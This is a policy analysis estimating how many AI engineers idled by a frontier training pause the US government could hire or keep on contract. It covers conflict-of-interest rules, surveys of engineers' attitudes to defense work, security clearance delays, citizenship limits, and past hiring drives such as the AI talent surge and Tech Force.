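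Smith reported that Kupor said recruits from companies would not have to sell their shares to join Tech Force. Rob Shriver, a former acting director of OPM, asked in response what rules would guard against conflicts of interest. *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, suggests that there is no general answer. Companies have to review each package of deferred shares, agency ethics offices may have to examine conflicts one at a time, and the result can change whenever the employee's project changes. LawAI expects the uncertainty to deter senior recruits most, because they have the most money at stake.

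Under a pause, engineers' shares in AI companies would matter most in verification work. An inspector who owned such shares would probably profit if the agreement failed, and no foreign government would trust that inspector's reports. Making inspectors sell would solve the problem but might lock in a large loss, because the price would have just fallen. The government could compensate them, but that would look like a bailout for people who were recently millionaires.

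The higher salaries also bring certain restrictions on work after government service. According to Kupor's memo, these begin at basic pay of $197,220, which is $20 above the General Schedule ceiling. For a year after leaving, people paid at least that much can't lobby their old agency on someone else's behalf. This would be a nuisance at most for an engineer who planned to go back to research, but it could matter to one who hoped to lead an AI company's government business.

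### What AI professionals told researchers before 2025

The most direct survey on willingness is now out of date. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, asked 160 AI professionals at American companies how they felt about working on AI projects funded by the Defense Department. About 38% were positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative. Willingness rose for humanitarian projects. The study's title quotes two respondents, one attracted by "cool projects" and the other unwilling to assist a "murderous American war machine".

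If today's frontier staff had the same views, 380 to 760 of the one or two thousand idled engineers would be favorable to defense work, enough to fill or nearly fill the smaller estimate of posts. But the sample was small, and it covered AI professionals in general, before large language models were widely known outside the field. The question was also about projects with defense funding, which someone can do without leaving a private employer. Joining the Defense Department at a lower salary is a much bigger commitment.

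In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and colleagues (2021) surveyed a group closer to frontier researchers: 524 people who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed having researchers work on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, but were much less opposed to other military uses, especially logistics. This survey is also dated, and many respondents were academics outside the United States. Both surveys still suggest that a single question about "defense work" would miss most of what people care about.

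Participants in an August 2024 roundtable described by Hague and colleagues were more optimistic. One argued that plenty of talented technologists want to work for the government and that agencies lose them by hiring too slowly, and the group quickly agreed. Some also recalled fellowship programs in which nearly everyone had stayed beyond the first term. These were impressions from people already interested in government hiring, and the technologists they had in mind weren't giving up a million dollars a year. Participants also noted that agencies sometimes put technical recruits straight into grades 13 to 15 to make the pay competitive, which can leave them little room for promotion.

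### Project Maven

Employees' actions provide less tidy evidence than a survey, but people risk more by signing a protest or quitting a job than by answering a survey question. The best-known case began in 2018, when Google employees learned that their company was helping with Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google should not be "in the business of war". Around a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

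Google had about 85,000 employees at the time, so roughly 5% signed and almost nobody left. This small minority was enough to change the company's policy, because Google badly needed to keep its AI researchers. The other 95% weren't necessarily willing to do military work. Many had probably never heard of the project, and others may have disliked it but not wanted to sign anything.

The industry has changed since. Google dropped its pledge against weapons in February 2025, and later that year it took one of the Pentagon's large AI contracts. Protest has also become riskier. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Engineers may be protesting less because they have come to accept defense work, or only because they have seen that they could be fired for objecting.

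### The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to use AI models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and to make every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. This led to a conflict with Anthropic, which already supplied models for classified work and wanted to continue, but insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that fire without human control.

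Anthropic refused to give way. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and added wording against domestic surveillance after heavy criticism.

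Staff at the competing companies largely sided with Anthropic, at least in public. Hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their leaders to refuse the same two uses. More than thirty employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic's suit. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement.

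The hundreds of people who signed the letter are a small share of two workforces, and the letter doesn't show how many of them train models. It is much better evidence of the terms on which engineers would accept military work. The Maven protesters wanted Google out of military work altogether, while the 2026 signers objected to two uses and left the rest open. Engineers with those views could evaluate models, defend networks or inspect foreign data centers without doing work they object to.

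A federal employee would have less power to insist on such limits. Anthropic could refuse to sign a contract, but an engineer on the department's payroll can't write exceptions into an assignment and, if they object to a lawful project, can usually only ask for a transfer or quit. Recruiters could reduce the problem by hiring people for a named task, such as verification, at an agency that does little else. The War Force campaign promised recruits access to "policymaking and national-scale impact" (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*), but many frontier engineers might care more about a written promise of what they would never have to build.

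The dispute probably also made recruiting from Anthropic harder. Its engineers have seen the department try to punish their employer, and some officials may not want to hire them. The dispute didn't end all cooperation, since by autumn Anthropic was reporting its cryptography findings to the NSA.

Many engineers would also judge a government by its attitude to the risks of AI. Hegseth wrote in the memo that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In July, more than 1,200 AI company employees asked for nearly the opposite when they urged Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown. A government that had signed a training pause would presumably have changed its view, and those employees would be the natural recruits for checking that other countries kept to the pause. They would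 be much harder to recruit for a team meant to restart training.

### The executives in the Army Reserve

By 2025, seven years after Maven, senior figures at leading AI companies were willing to wear a uniform in public. That June the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defense software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, an adviser at the startup Thinking Machines Lab and former chief research officer of OpenAI.

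They accepted on very easy terms. Each was to advise the Army on technology for about 120 hours a year, partly from home, while keeping a civilian career, so they gave up almost no income. Executives who sell to governments also have business reasons to be on good terms with the Army that a pretraining engineer lacks. These four volunteers are therefore weak evidence of how many engineers would take a full-time post at $197,200.

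Reserve service might suit idled engineers, because they could keep the salary of a private job and give the government only a few weeks a year. But that is too little time for most of the work. If 500 engineers each served 120 hours a year, they would supply 60,000 hours, about as much as 30 full-time employees. That could be useful for occasional expert advice or for reviewing suspicious code, but it would not staff an inspectorate. Other countries might also reasonably ask why the army of a state that had paused training kept a list of 500 people who knew how to resume it.

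## How long do security clearances take, and who cannot get one?

An engineer who accepts a defense job may wait most of a year to start the main work, because much of it requires a security clearance. A clearance is a government decision that a person can be trusted with secret information, and nobody may see such information without one. In mid-2026 a Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee took eight months on average. A government could shorten the wait for a few thousand people it badly wanted, but it would find the citizenship rule much harder to get around. That rule probably excludes more than a third of the engineers.

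### One applicant's route to a clearance

Suppose an American who has trained models at an AI company accepts a job with a defense contractor, adapting them for Army intelligence. To apply for a clearance, the engineer first needs a conditional job offer and a sponsor for the application, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND Corporation guide by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues. The engineer then completes a long questionnaire and gives fingerprints, and the agency checks identity, citizenship, credit and criminal records in government databases.

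Next, an investigator verifies the answers, searches more records and interviews the engineer, references and other contacts. An adjudicator, the official who makes the decision, then reads the file and applies national guidelines. Some agencies add a medical or psychological exam, or a polygraph, which records signs such as pulse and breathing during questioning. The CIA and the NSA both use polygraphs.

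Security clearances have three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, based on how much damage a leak of the information could do. The most sensitive intelligence is held in separate compartments, and even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see it. At every level, people may see only the information they need for their job.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of the government's background investigations. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, published the agency's averages for defense contractors' employees in summer 2026.

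| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation (preparing and sending the application) | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

At both levels, more than half of the time goes on adjudication, after the investigator has finished.

These waits are too long for the start of a training pause. An engineer who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the first day would typically receive it four months after the draft treaty's 120-day deadline for declaring large chip clusters. According to LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), even the government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, though some of that may overlap with the vetting.

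The Energy Department has its own clearances, called L and Q, because US law treats nuclear weapons information as a separate category of secret. They offer no shortcut, because under the government's current reforms L requires the same tier of investigation as Secret, and Q the same tier as Top Secret. A pretraining engineer would need a Q clearance for weapons work at Lawrence Livermore but might need none at Argonne, where most research is unclassified.

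### Why official figures range from 60 days to 243

The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, gives 60 days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, and 40 days for moderate-risk ones, which include Secret. Those figures cover only the investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases, so a Top Secret clearance can take longer than two months. The main published figures for Top Secret compare as follows.

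| Average | Stages | Cases | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | Investigation only | Fastest 90% of DCSA's high-risk cases | April–June 2026 |
| 97 days | Investigation only | All defense contractor cases | Summer 2026 |
| 206 days | Whole process | Fastest 90% across the government | January–March 2025 |
| 243 days | Whole process | All defense contractor cases | Summer 2026 |

The 206-day figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Czyz, its director for defense issues, told a House subcommittee in *Personnel Vetting* (2026) that the goal was 114 days.

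Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases matters a great deal for idled engineers because many of them have complicated foreign ties. If the 60-day and 97-day averages covered the same people, the slowest tenth would have to average about 430 days for the investigation alone. The groups differ, so this figure only illustrates how long a difficult case might take.

The older data also contain errors. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were wrong, mostly because of one mistake at DCSA. It should have removed the slowest tenth of cases once, by total time, and used the remaining cases for every average. But it also removed the slowest tenth separately at each stage, which made every stage look faster than it was. For one agency,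 the reported initiation time was 28 days instead of 36.

DCSA made this mistake from 2020 to 2024, so during those years the government told Congress and the public that clearances were faster than they were. The agency has since corrected its method. The official times also left out up to 15 days spent completing and correcting the form, because they were counted from when the applicant submitted it. GAO chose the seven agencies itself, so its error rates don't apply to the whole government, but those agencies are responsible for data on more than 90% of people with clearances. The 243-day average, which includes slow cases, is better for planning than any of the earlier figures.

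### Starting before the check is finished

Most new recruits start work before the final decision. An agency can make a preliminary determination based on a clean form, fingerprints and the most informative database checks, which lets someone start while the full investigation continues. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers in vetting have this option.

That share is probably too high for the jobs that idled engineers would take. Only about half of agencies supplied data, and the count includes every kind of federal post. Preliminary determinations jumped in spring 2026 partly because the Agriculture Department tripled its number of the lowest-level cases. Jobs such as crop inspection require much less scrutiny than codebreaking.

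Starting work also doesn't guarantee access to classified information. Walsh and colleagues note that only some agencies grant an interim clearance after the first checks, and an agency can withdraw one at any time. An interim Top Secret clearance doesn't by itself give access to the compartments that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Agencies have good reason to be cautious, because people who lose a clearance still know what they have read.

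An engineer could build software or test models on an unclassified network while waiting. But on a two-year appointment like those in the War Force program, a 243-day wait would take up a third of the term. For the NSA's most sensitive work, an early start might mean little more than a salary and a desk outside the secure area, though that would at least keep the engineer from taking another job.

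### Would thousands of engineers overload the system?

Pending investigations at DCSA rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the spring quarter, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Some of the increase came from alerts about people who already had clearances, and some came from a surge in requests by the military and other agencies.

Idled engineers would add little to the number of pending cases. If 3,000 applied at once, which is more than the one or two thousand estimated for the United States and its allies, they would add about 2% to the 152,000 cases pending. DCSA conducts around two million investigations a year, so 3,000 is roughly half a day's intake. The engineers' cases would be harder than average, since many would need Top Secret clearances, and they would also add to adjudicators' work. But a government that had just signed a treaty on AI could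 give them priority.

Even small groups of recruits wait under the present system. In September the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects government networks, said about 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). CISA's recruits have to go through the same slow stages as everyone else.

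### How many of the engineers are foreigners?

Only US citizens can hold an ordinary security clearance. Nobody has published the share of frontier training staff who are citizens, and the available figures measure other things.

The closest estimate, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites this estimate and adds that company-level figures are not public. Many of these researchers have since become citizens, and some were born American and studied elsewhere. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that when Meta named the first 11 researchers for its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 were immigrants and seven had been born in China. That sample is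 very small, and it doesn't include citizenship.

Foreign citizens earn most of the doctorates that American universities award in AI-related fields, according to the legal site Lawfare, though some of those graduates leave the country and others become U.S. citizens. EIG, a Washington think tank, estimates that people on H-1B visas, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, make up 4.3% of the country's AI workforce. But that workforce includes far more than the staff who train frontier models, and the estimate leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas.

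If between a third and a half of the researchers in that 70% are now citizens, 35% to 47% of the whole group are not. A reasonable guess is about 40%, which would leave at most 600 to 1,200 of the one or two thousand idled engineers able to apply for a clearance. The true number would be lower, because some of the engineers work in allied countries and are citizens there.

That could still be enough people to fill the secret jobs. Cryptography, cybersecurity and adapting models on classified networks account for 250 to 800 of the 450 to 1,350 possible posts, and most of those would need a clearance. But agencies would choose from a smaller group, and many eligible engineers would turn the jobs down.

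The more serious problem is that the rule excludes foreigners, who are more likely than Americans to have an attractive job waiting in another country. One motive for hiring idled engineers is to stop them from working on forbidden training for someone else. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China's AI industry is increasingly attractive to researchers who have gone abroad, now that Chinese companies and universities do frontier work themselves. A researcher's return to China would matter less if China had joined the pause and kept to it, but an American agency that suspected China of cheating would worry most about the people it couldn't hire.

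### The exceptions for foreigners

An executive order from 1995 lets agencies give a foreigner with special expertise limited access to secrets for a particular project. The agency needs a compelling reason, and investigators must be able to check the person's past ten years. The agency can't share anything more sensitive than the US government would release to the person's own country, and Pentagon rules also cap access at the Secret level. A British or Canadian engineer might qualify for some work, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not.

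Foreigners can work on unclassified research at national laboratories. As many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, were approved for access to the laboratories in recent years, according to a letter from senators quoted by The Washington Times (2026). The senators wanted the practice to end. A training pause would strengthen their case, because Argonne is due to have the largest publicly announced government AI computer and a foreign engineer might not need a clearance to work near it.

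Contracts that leave engineers at AI companies are the broadest exception, but export law limits even these. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. Just Security points out that a test of whether a model can help build weapons could release such technology to the person running it. Each export license application covers one employee. Under the stricter rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese nationals. These rules would keep some former training staff out of evaluation, one of the jobs that suit them best.

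On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone until the department lifted the order on June 30. A similar order during a pause could suddenly end any plan to keep foreign engineers busy at their old companies.

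### Relatives, foreign assets and drugs

Becoming a citizen makes an engineer eligible to apply, but the adjudicator must still consider foreign ties. The guidelines cover foreign influence, such as a parent whom another government could threaten, and foreign preference, meaning signs that someone favors another country's interests. Property or investments abroad can also count against an applicant. None of these automatically disqualifies an applicant. The decision depends largely on the country, how close the ties are and what the job involves. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects.

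An engineer born in China, with parents in Shanghai and a share in the family apartment, couldn't be sure of getting a clearance and would probably wait a long time for a decision. Investigators can't easily check records or interview neighbors there. An agency that wanted to hire quickly might choose a less experienced engineer with no such ties. That would be sensible for security, but it would leave the better engineer free to work elsewhere.

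Past drug use probably deters more people than it disqualifies. LawAI lists it among the barriers to recruiting AI experts, especially in Silicon Valley, where it says drug use is more common. California allows recreational cannabis use by adults, but federal law doesn't. An agency can't clear a current user of illegal drugs, though it can accept past use after weighing how recent and frequent it was. Applicants who have used drugs must either admit a federal offense on the clearance form or lie, and lying can disqualify someone whose drug use alone would not have.

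### What would shorten the wait?

DCSA already uses AI on background checks and says it has cut parts of the work from "months to hours". One of its officials described using AI for many very small decisions, which then go to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Using AI only for investigations would help less than it seems, because a Top Secret applicant would still wait 147 days even if the 97-day investigation took a single day.

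Faster adjudication could shorten the wait more than faster investigation. If adjudicators decided the engineers' files first, and did so in two weeks instead of 126 days, the wait would fall by 112 days, which is longer than the whole investigation takes. They could do that without any new technology. Hard cases would remain slow, since adjudicators may have to wait for more information. The government also plans to automate some decisions, but only in low-risk cases. Czyz testified that the Pentagon expected to finish the computer system needed for this in 2019 and now aims for 2027.

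Priority processing has some official support. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for a new type of contract that would speed up clearances for startups (Vincent, 2026, *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances*). The same idea could cover engineers whose companies keep them on under a government contract.

Clearing people before a pause begins would work better than rushing to clear them afterward. LawAI proposes a national reserve of already vetted AI experts whom the government can call up in a crisis. Treaty negotiations would probably last longer than the 243 days needed to clear an average applicant. Someone who already has a clearance can move to another part of the Department of War after about two days of processing. The NSA's possible rule on cryptography research would also mean that some company researchers had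 clearances before any pause. LawAI also recommends granting more waivers for past drug use, which would cost almost nothing.

None of these measures helps foreigners, so the remaining option is to create more jobs that involve no secrets. Verification is the most promising source of such jobs. Because American and Chinese inspectors would examine the same code and data, an inspection system that relied on American secrets couldn't work. Many inspectors and auditors could therefore do their jobs without a Top Secret clearance, though their governments would still want to vet them. An international inspectorate could also hire people whom no American agency would clear, including Chinese engineers in California, if both governments trusted them.

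## How many engineers have US hiring drives brought in, and how many could they?

The US government has run two large drives for technologists since 2023. The AI talent surge hired about 250 people in its first year, and Tech Force had about 500 at work eleven months after its launch. Very few of these hires seem to have trained large models. If a training pause idled 3,000 engineers, federal agencies would hire between 60 and 700 of them in the first year, by a rough estimate. Paying AI companies to keep them on staff could cover perhaps 300 to 1,700.

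### The AI talent surge

President Biden started a federal hiring surge with an executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023. White House and personnel officials formed a task force to run the surge. They opened a single website for applicants, held career fairs and expanded fellowship programs that place technologists in agencies for a year or two.

OPM gave agencies two authorities to speed up hiring. One, direct hire authority, let them skip the usual scoring and ranking of applicants for AI jobs in six occupations, including computer scientist and data scientist. The other let them appoint temporary staff for up to four years. About 30% of AI job announcements used direct hire, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024).

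Agencies found applicants easily. Two of the fellowship programs received more than 2,500 applications for AI-related roles in two weeks. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, said agencies had been "flooded with applications of really high-quality people" who knew they would earn less (Axios, *AI executive order hits 6-month mark*, 2024).

Agencies hired more than 150 people by the end of March 2024, and the fellowship and similar programs added 22. The total passed 200 by July, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), and 250 by the end of October, according to its *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The pace slowed from about 34 hires a month in the first five months to about 11 a month afterward. The goal was at least 500 by the end of September 2025, according to Federal News Network's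 *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*, which would have required about 23 hires a month for another eleven months.

That goal left out the Defense Department, which planned to add more than 2,500 people in AI and related roles by the end of fiscal 2024 and more than 9,000 by the end of fiscal 2025. Those were the only plans from the period large enough to take in every idled engineer. There seems to be no public record of how many people the department hired under them.

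### What the recruits did

The headline figure of 250 covers "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which include product managers, economists, civil rights lawyers and technical recruiters as well as engineers. Some of the recruits wrote policy on the government's own use of AI or advised agencies on what to buy. Others looked for ways to speed up permits, shorten waits at Social Security and help veterans track their medical care. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Corps, which had just over 30 of its planned 50 members by October 2024. Its members studied whether AI could forecast supply shortages and help investigators who work on fentanyl and child exploitation.

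Nobody published a count of recruits who had trained large models. The task force wanted software engineers who could build systems for training models, so a few recruits may have had that experience, most likely at the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. But almost none of the work officials described required it. The surge shows that agencies can attract capable technologists at federal salaries, but it provides very little evidence about whether they can attract people who train frontier models.

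### The 2025 cuts

Most of the recruits lost their jobs within months of President Trump's return to office in January 2025, according to former officials quoted in *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired By Biden* (Bennett, 2025). Angelica Quirarte, who had helped hire about 250 of them, estimated in April 2025 that about 10%, or roughly 25 people, were still in government.

Her estimate may be too low. The U.S. Digital Corps, one of the surge's fellowship programs, graduated its largest class in July 2026 (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). The fellowship lasts two years, and as of May 2026 the program had taken in no new class since Trump's return, so these graduates must have joined in 2024. LawAI counted 70 fellows in the 2024 class, though not all of them worked on AI.

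Agencies can dismiss federal employees much more easily during their initial probationary period, and many of the surge's recruits were still in theirs when the cuts began, according to Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026). Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), fired hundreds of recent technology hires along with thousands of other probationary and fixed-term staff. The administration also closed 18F, a team that built digital services for agencies, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the U.S. DOGE Service.

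The cuts threatened model testing too. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) describes the administration's plan in February 2025 to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, the AI Safety Institute's parent agency. Frazier argues that the government would lose technical skill without changing its direction, because NIST mostly carries out policies that others set. This is his reply to a possible defense of the plan, that removing cautious staff would speed up AI progress.

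By May 2026 the government had lost more than 16,500 information technology workers, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

Similar cuts during a pause would be worse than never hiring the engineers. Dismissed staff would return to the job market knowing how their agency looked for forbidden training, and some would be angry. The 2025 cuts could also make recruiting harder. Deirdre Mulligan, a critic of the administration who directed the White House's AI office under Biden, told Bennett that many people would now "think twice" about government work. Tech Force soon attracted thousands of applicants anyway, but most were early in their careers and had less to lose than an engineer with a job at an AI company.

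### Tech Force

In December 2025 OPM announced Tech Force, a plan to place early-career technologists in agencies for two years. The first partner companies, which included OpenAI, Meta and xAI but not Anthropic, agreed to help with training and lend experienced managers. OPM aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

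OPM tests and interviews the applicants, then gives agencies shared lists of those who pass. Each agency chooses whom to hire and pays for them from its own budget. The first group moved through these stages as follows.

| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| By early March | About 35,000 people had expressed interest and just under 10,000 had applied |
| Mid-April | Just over 700 vetted candidates on the lists |
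| Late May | 180 to 200 hired, of whom about 10 had started work |
| June 2 | 911 vetted candidates available |
| Later in June | About 60 at work |
| November 17 | About 500 at work |

The application figures come from Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026), and the November count comes from FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Between late May and mid-November, about 85 people started work each month. At that pace, Tech Force would reach 1,000 in May 2027, more than a year late.

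A shortage of candidates did not cause the delay. In early June, Kupor told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (2026) that 911 people had passed the tests and were available. He urged agencies to set targets for interviews and offers, and to remove obstacles such as unconfirmed funding, delays in starting security checks and too few interviewers.

The older Presidential Management Fellows program had the same weakness, since it also selected finalists centrally and left the hiring to agencies. LawAI points out that about half of its finalists in the ten years before it closed in 2025 never got a federal job. An $8,000 fee for each finalist discouraged agencies, and some finalists probably took other jobs while they waited.

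Sam Corcos, the Treasury's chief information officer, called the candidates "likely the strongest pool of technical talent ever assembled in government" and said in April that he had recruited more than 100 of them, according to FedScoop's *OPM is floating hundreds of Tech Force candidates to agencies*. It was unclear how many of the 100 had only received offers. Six weeks later, Tech Force had made no more than 200 hires across the whole government, so the Treasury alone may have accounted for half of them. In November, Kupor said the program was "going really well", and an OPM spokesperson said it would reach its goal.

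Critics make two complaints. Some former federal technologists find it ironic that the administration is recruiting people so soon after it dismissed others with similar skills. Newhouse (2026), in *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*, notes that OPM is using methods the Biden administration also used. The other complaint is about what two-year recruits can achieve. Brookings argues that permanent staff who dislike a change can wait for temporary technologists to leave, and that agencies need lasting technical careers. The second complaint is more serious for a training pause that might last decades, because an inspectorate that replaced its experts every two years would soon run out of people who had ever trained a frontier model.

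Tech Force is also looking for people with different backgrounds from idled AI engineers. OPM's June lists covered software engineers, data analysts and project managers, but not AI researchers. Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) cites one person familiar with the program, who said applicants lacked the experience typical of grade 14, the level at which they join. An idled pretraining engineer would have far more experience than the work requires.

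The managers companies lend are a closer match. They take unpaid leave and keep shares they have earned but not yet received. The Justice Department approved this arrangement in March 2026. In late May, only about 15 people were in line for these posts, too few to show whether the arrangement would work for hundreds of engineers. The first was due to start the following week.

### War Force

War Force, the Pentagon's version of Tech Force, began recruiting in June 2026. A defense official said it would hire hundreds of engineers in addition to Tech Force's 1,000, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon seeks to hire ‘hundreds’ of software engineers for 2-year tours*. The Pentagon's AI office planned to use it extensively. *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ campaign in push for software engineers* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the application deadline moved from July 10 to July 17, with interviews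 continuing into August.

Neither OPM nor the Pentagon appears to have published the number of people hired, and it is unclear whether Kupor's November figure of 500 includes any War Force recruits. Terrill cites a report that about 7,600 of the Pentagon's information technology staff have left, so even a successful campaign, with 500 recruits, would replace only about 7% of them.

### Which delays would a crisis remove?

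A president who had just signed a training pause could remove several delays almost at once. The main one is that agencies have given Tech Force low priority, making it compete with their other hiring. Some personnel offices were also unsure which rules applied. For example, they didn't know whether they had to offer the jobs first to laid-off federal employees, though this wasn't required. A clear order from the White House would settle such questions in a day.

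Security clearances can also take only days in a few favored cases. LawAI cites examples from *Unit X*, Raj Shah and Christopher Kirchhoff's book about the Defense Innovation Unit, in which staff moved that fast once they knew that the head of their agency or the White House cared. Several hundred idled engineers could plausibly be cleared as quickly. Agencies already have legal authority to hire without ranking applicants, and Tech Force uses it.

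Other delays would remain, starting with funding. An agency can't hire people it has no budget for, and only Congress can provide new funds on the scale a pause would need. Congress might act quickly in a crisis, but it would also be arguing about the treaty itself.

Personnel offices can handle only a limited number of urgent cases, and LawAI doubts that understaffed ones could keep up an emergency pace for long. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, said in June that getting new staff started was slow even when Tech Force supplied the candidates. Her department oversees the national laboratories, where many pretraining engineers would fit best.

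Ethics officials would also still have to review engineers' shares case by case, and veterans would still have a legal preference in hiring. Pete Waterman, who directs the program that approves cloud services for federal use, wrote in an August post that this preference had made Tech Force hiring difficult, and he spent time on administrative leave because of the post. Congress created the preference to reward military service, and suspending it for AI engineers who had recently been earning a million dollars a year would be politically hard.

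The last delay is finding people to run the work. Engineers need projects that are ready for them and managers who understand what they can do. The government dismissed many such managers in 2025 and can't replace them simply by issuing an order. AI companies could help by lending managers, but they would be reorganizing at the same time.

### How many of 3,000 idled engineers would agencies hire?

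Suppose a pause idled 3,000 engineers. This is a demanding test, since the earlier estimate for the United States and its allies was one or two thousand. First-year federal hires would equal the number idled multiplied by three shares: the share who are US citizens, the share of those citizens willing to take a federal job, and the share of willing citizens who clear vetting and start within a year. Hires could not exceed the number of funded posts.

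No one has measured these inputs for frontier training staff, so every figure in the table is an assumption, and some are closer to guesses than others.

| Input | Low case | High case | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idled engineers | 3,000 | 3,000 | A round number for the test |
| US citizens | 53% | 65% | Derived from a 2023 estimate of how many leading researchers were born or educated abroad |
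| Willing to take a federal job | 10% | 40% | The high figure is near the 38% who felt positive about defense-funded projects in the 2020 survey; the low one allows for the pay cut |
| Vetted and at work within a year | 40% | 90% | Low assumes present delays; high assumes White House priority |
| Candidates available | 64 | 702 | The four figures above multiplied together |
| Funded posts | 300 | 1,350 | Low is about the size of War Force; high is the largest earlier estimate of suitable work |
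| **First-year hires** | **64** | **702** | The smaller of the two figures above |

In the low case, for example, 3,000 × 0.53 × 0.10 × 0.40 comes to about 64.

Willingness affects the number of hires most. Starting from the low case, raising only the share of citizens to its high value gives 78 hires. Raising only the share vetted in time gives 143, and raising only willingness gives 254. A government with limited time should therefore put more effort into improving the offer than into speeding up background checks. It can improve the offer by raising the pay limits, promising engineers a particular task and giving them some protection from dismissal.

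Funding doesn't limit hiring in either case, but it easily could. If 702 engineers were ready to start and Congress had funded only 300 posts, the government would turn away more than half of them. Tech Force has had a milder version of this problem, with hundreds of vetted candidates waiting for agencies to find the money and staff to take them on.

The past drives hired 250 and 500 people in roughly a year, both within the estimated range. But they recruited from the whole country, while this estimate draws on only 3,000 people, so hiring 702 in twelve months, nearly a quarter of the profession, would be remarkable. The estimate leaves out foreigners whom national laboratories could employ on unclassified research, so the true figure could be somewhat higher.

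If there were 300 engineers important enough that a rival would care where they went, the same percentages would mean that agencies hired only 6 to 70 of them in the first year. Recruiters could hire more by pursuing them individually, but these engineers also have the most money and the best alternatives.

### How many could the government pay companies to keep?

The same calculation works for the contract route, which leaves engineers at their AI companies, but the assumptions are different.

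| Input | Low case | High case | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idled engineers | 3,000 | 3,000 | As before |
| Legally able to do the work | 80% | 95% | Unclassified work is open to foreigners, but export rules exclude some |
| Willing to stay and do it | 50% | 85% | They keep their employer and most of their pay, but some would leave or object to government work |
| At work within a year | 60% | 95% | No clearance needed, but contracts take time to negotiate |
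| Engineers available | 720 | 2,301 | The four figures above multiplied together |
| Posts the budget can pay for | 312 | 1,684 | $400 million at $1.28 million each; $800 million at $475,000 each |
| **Engineers kept in the first year** | **312** | **1,684** | The smaller of the two figures above |

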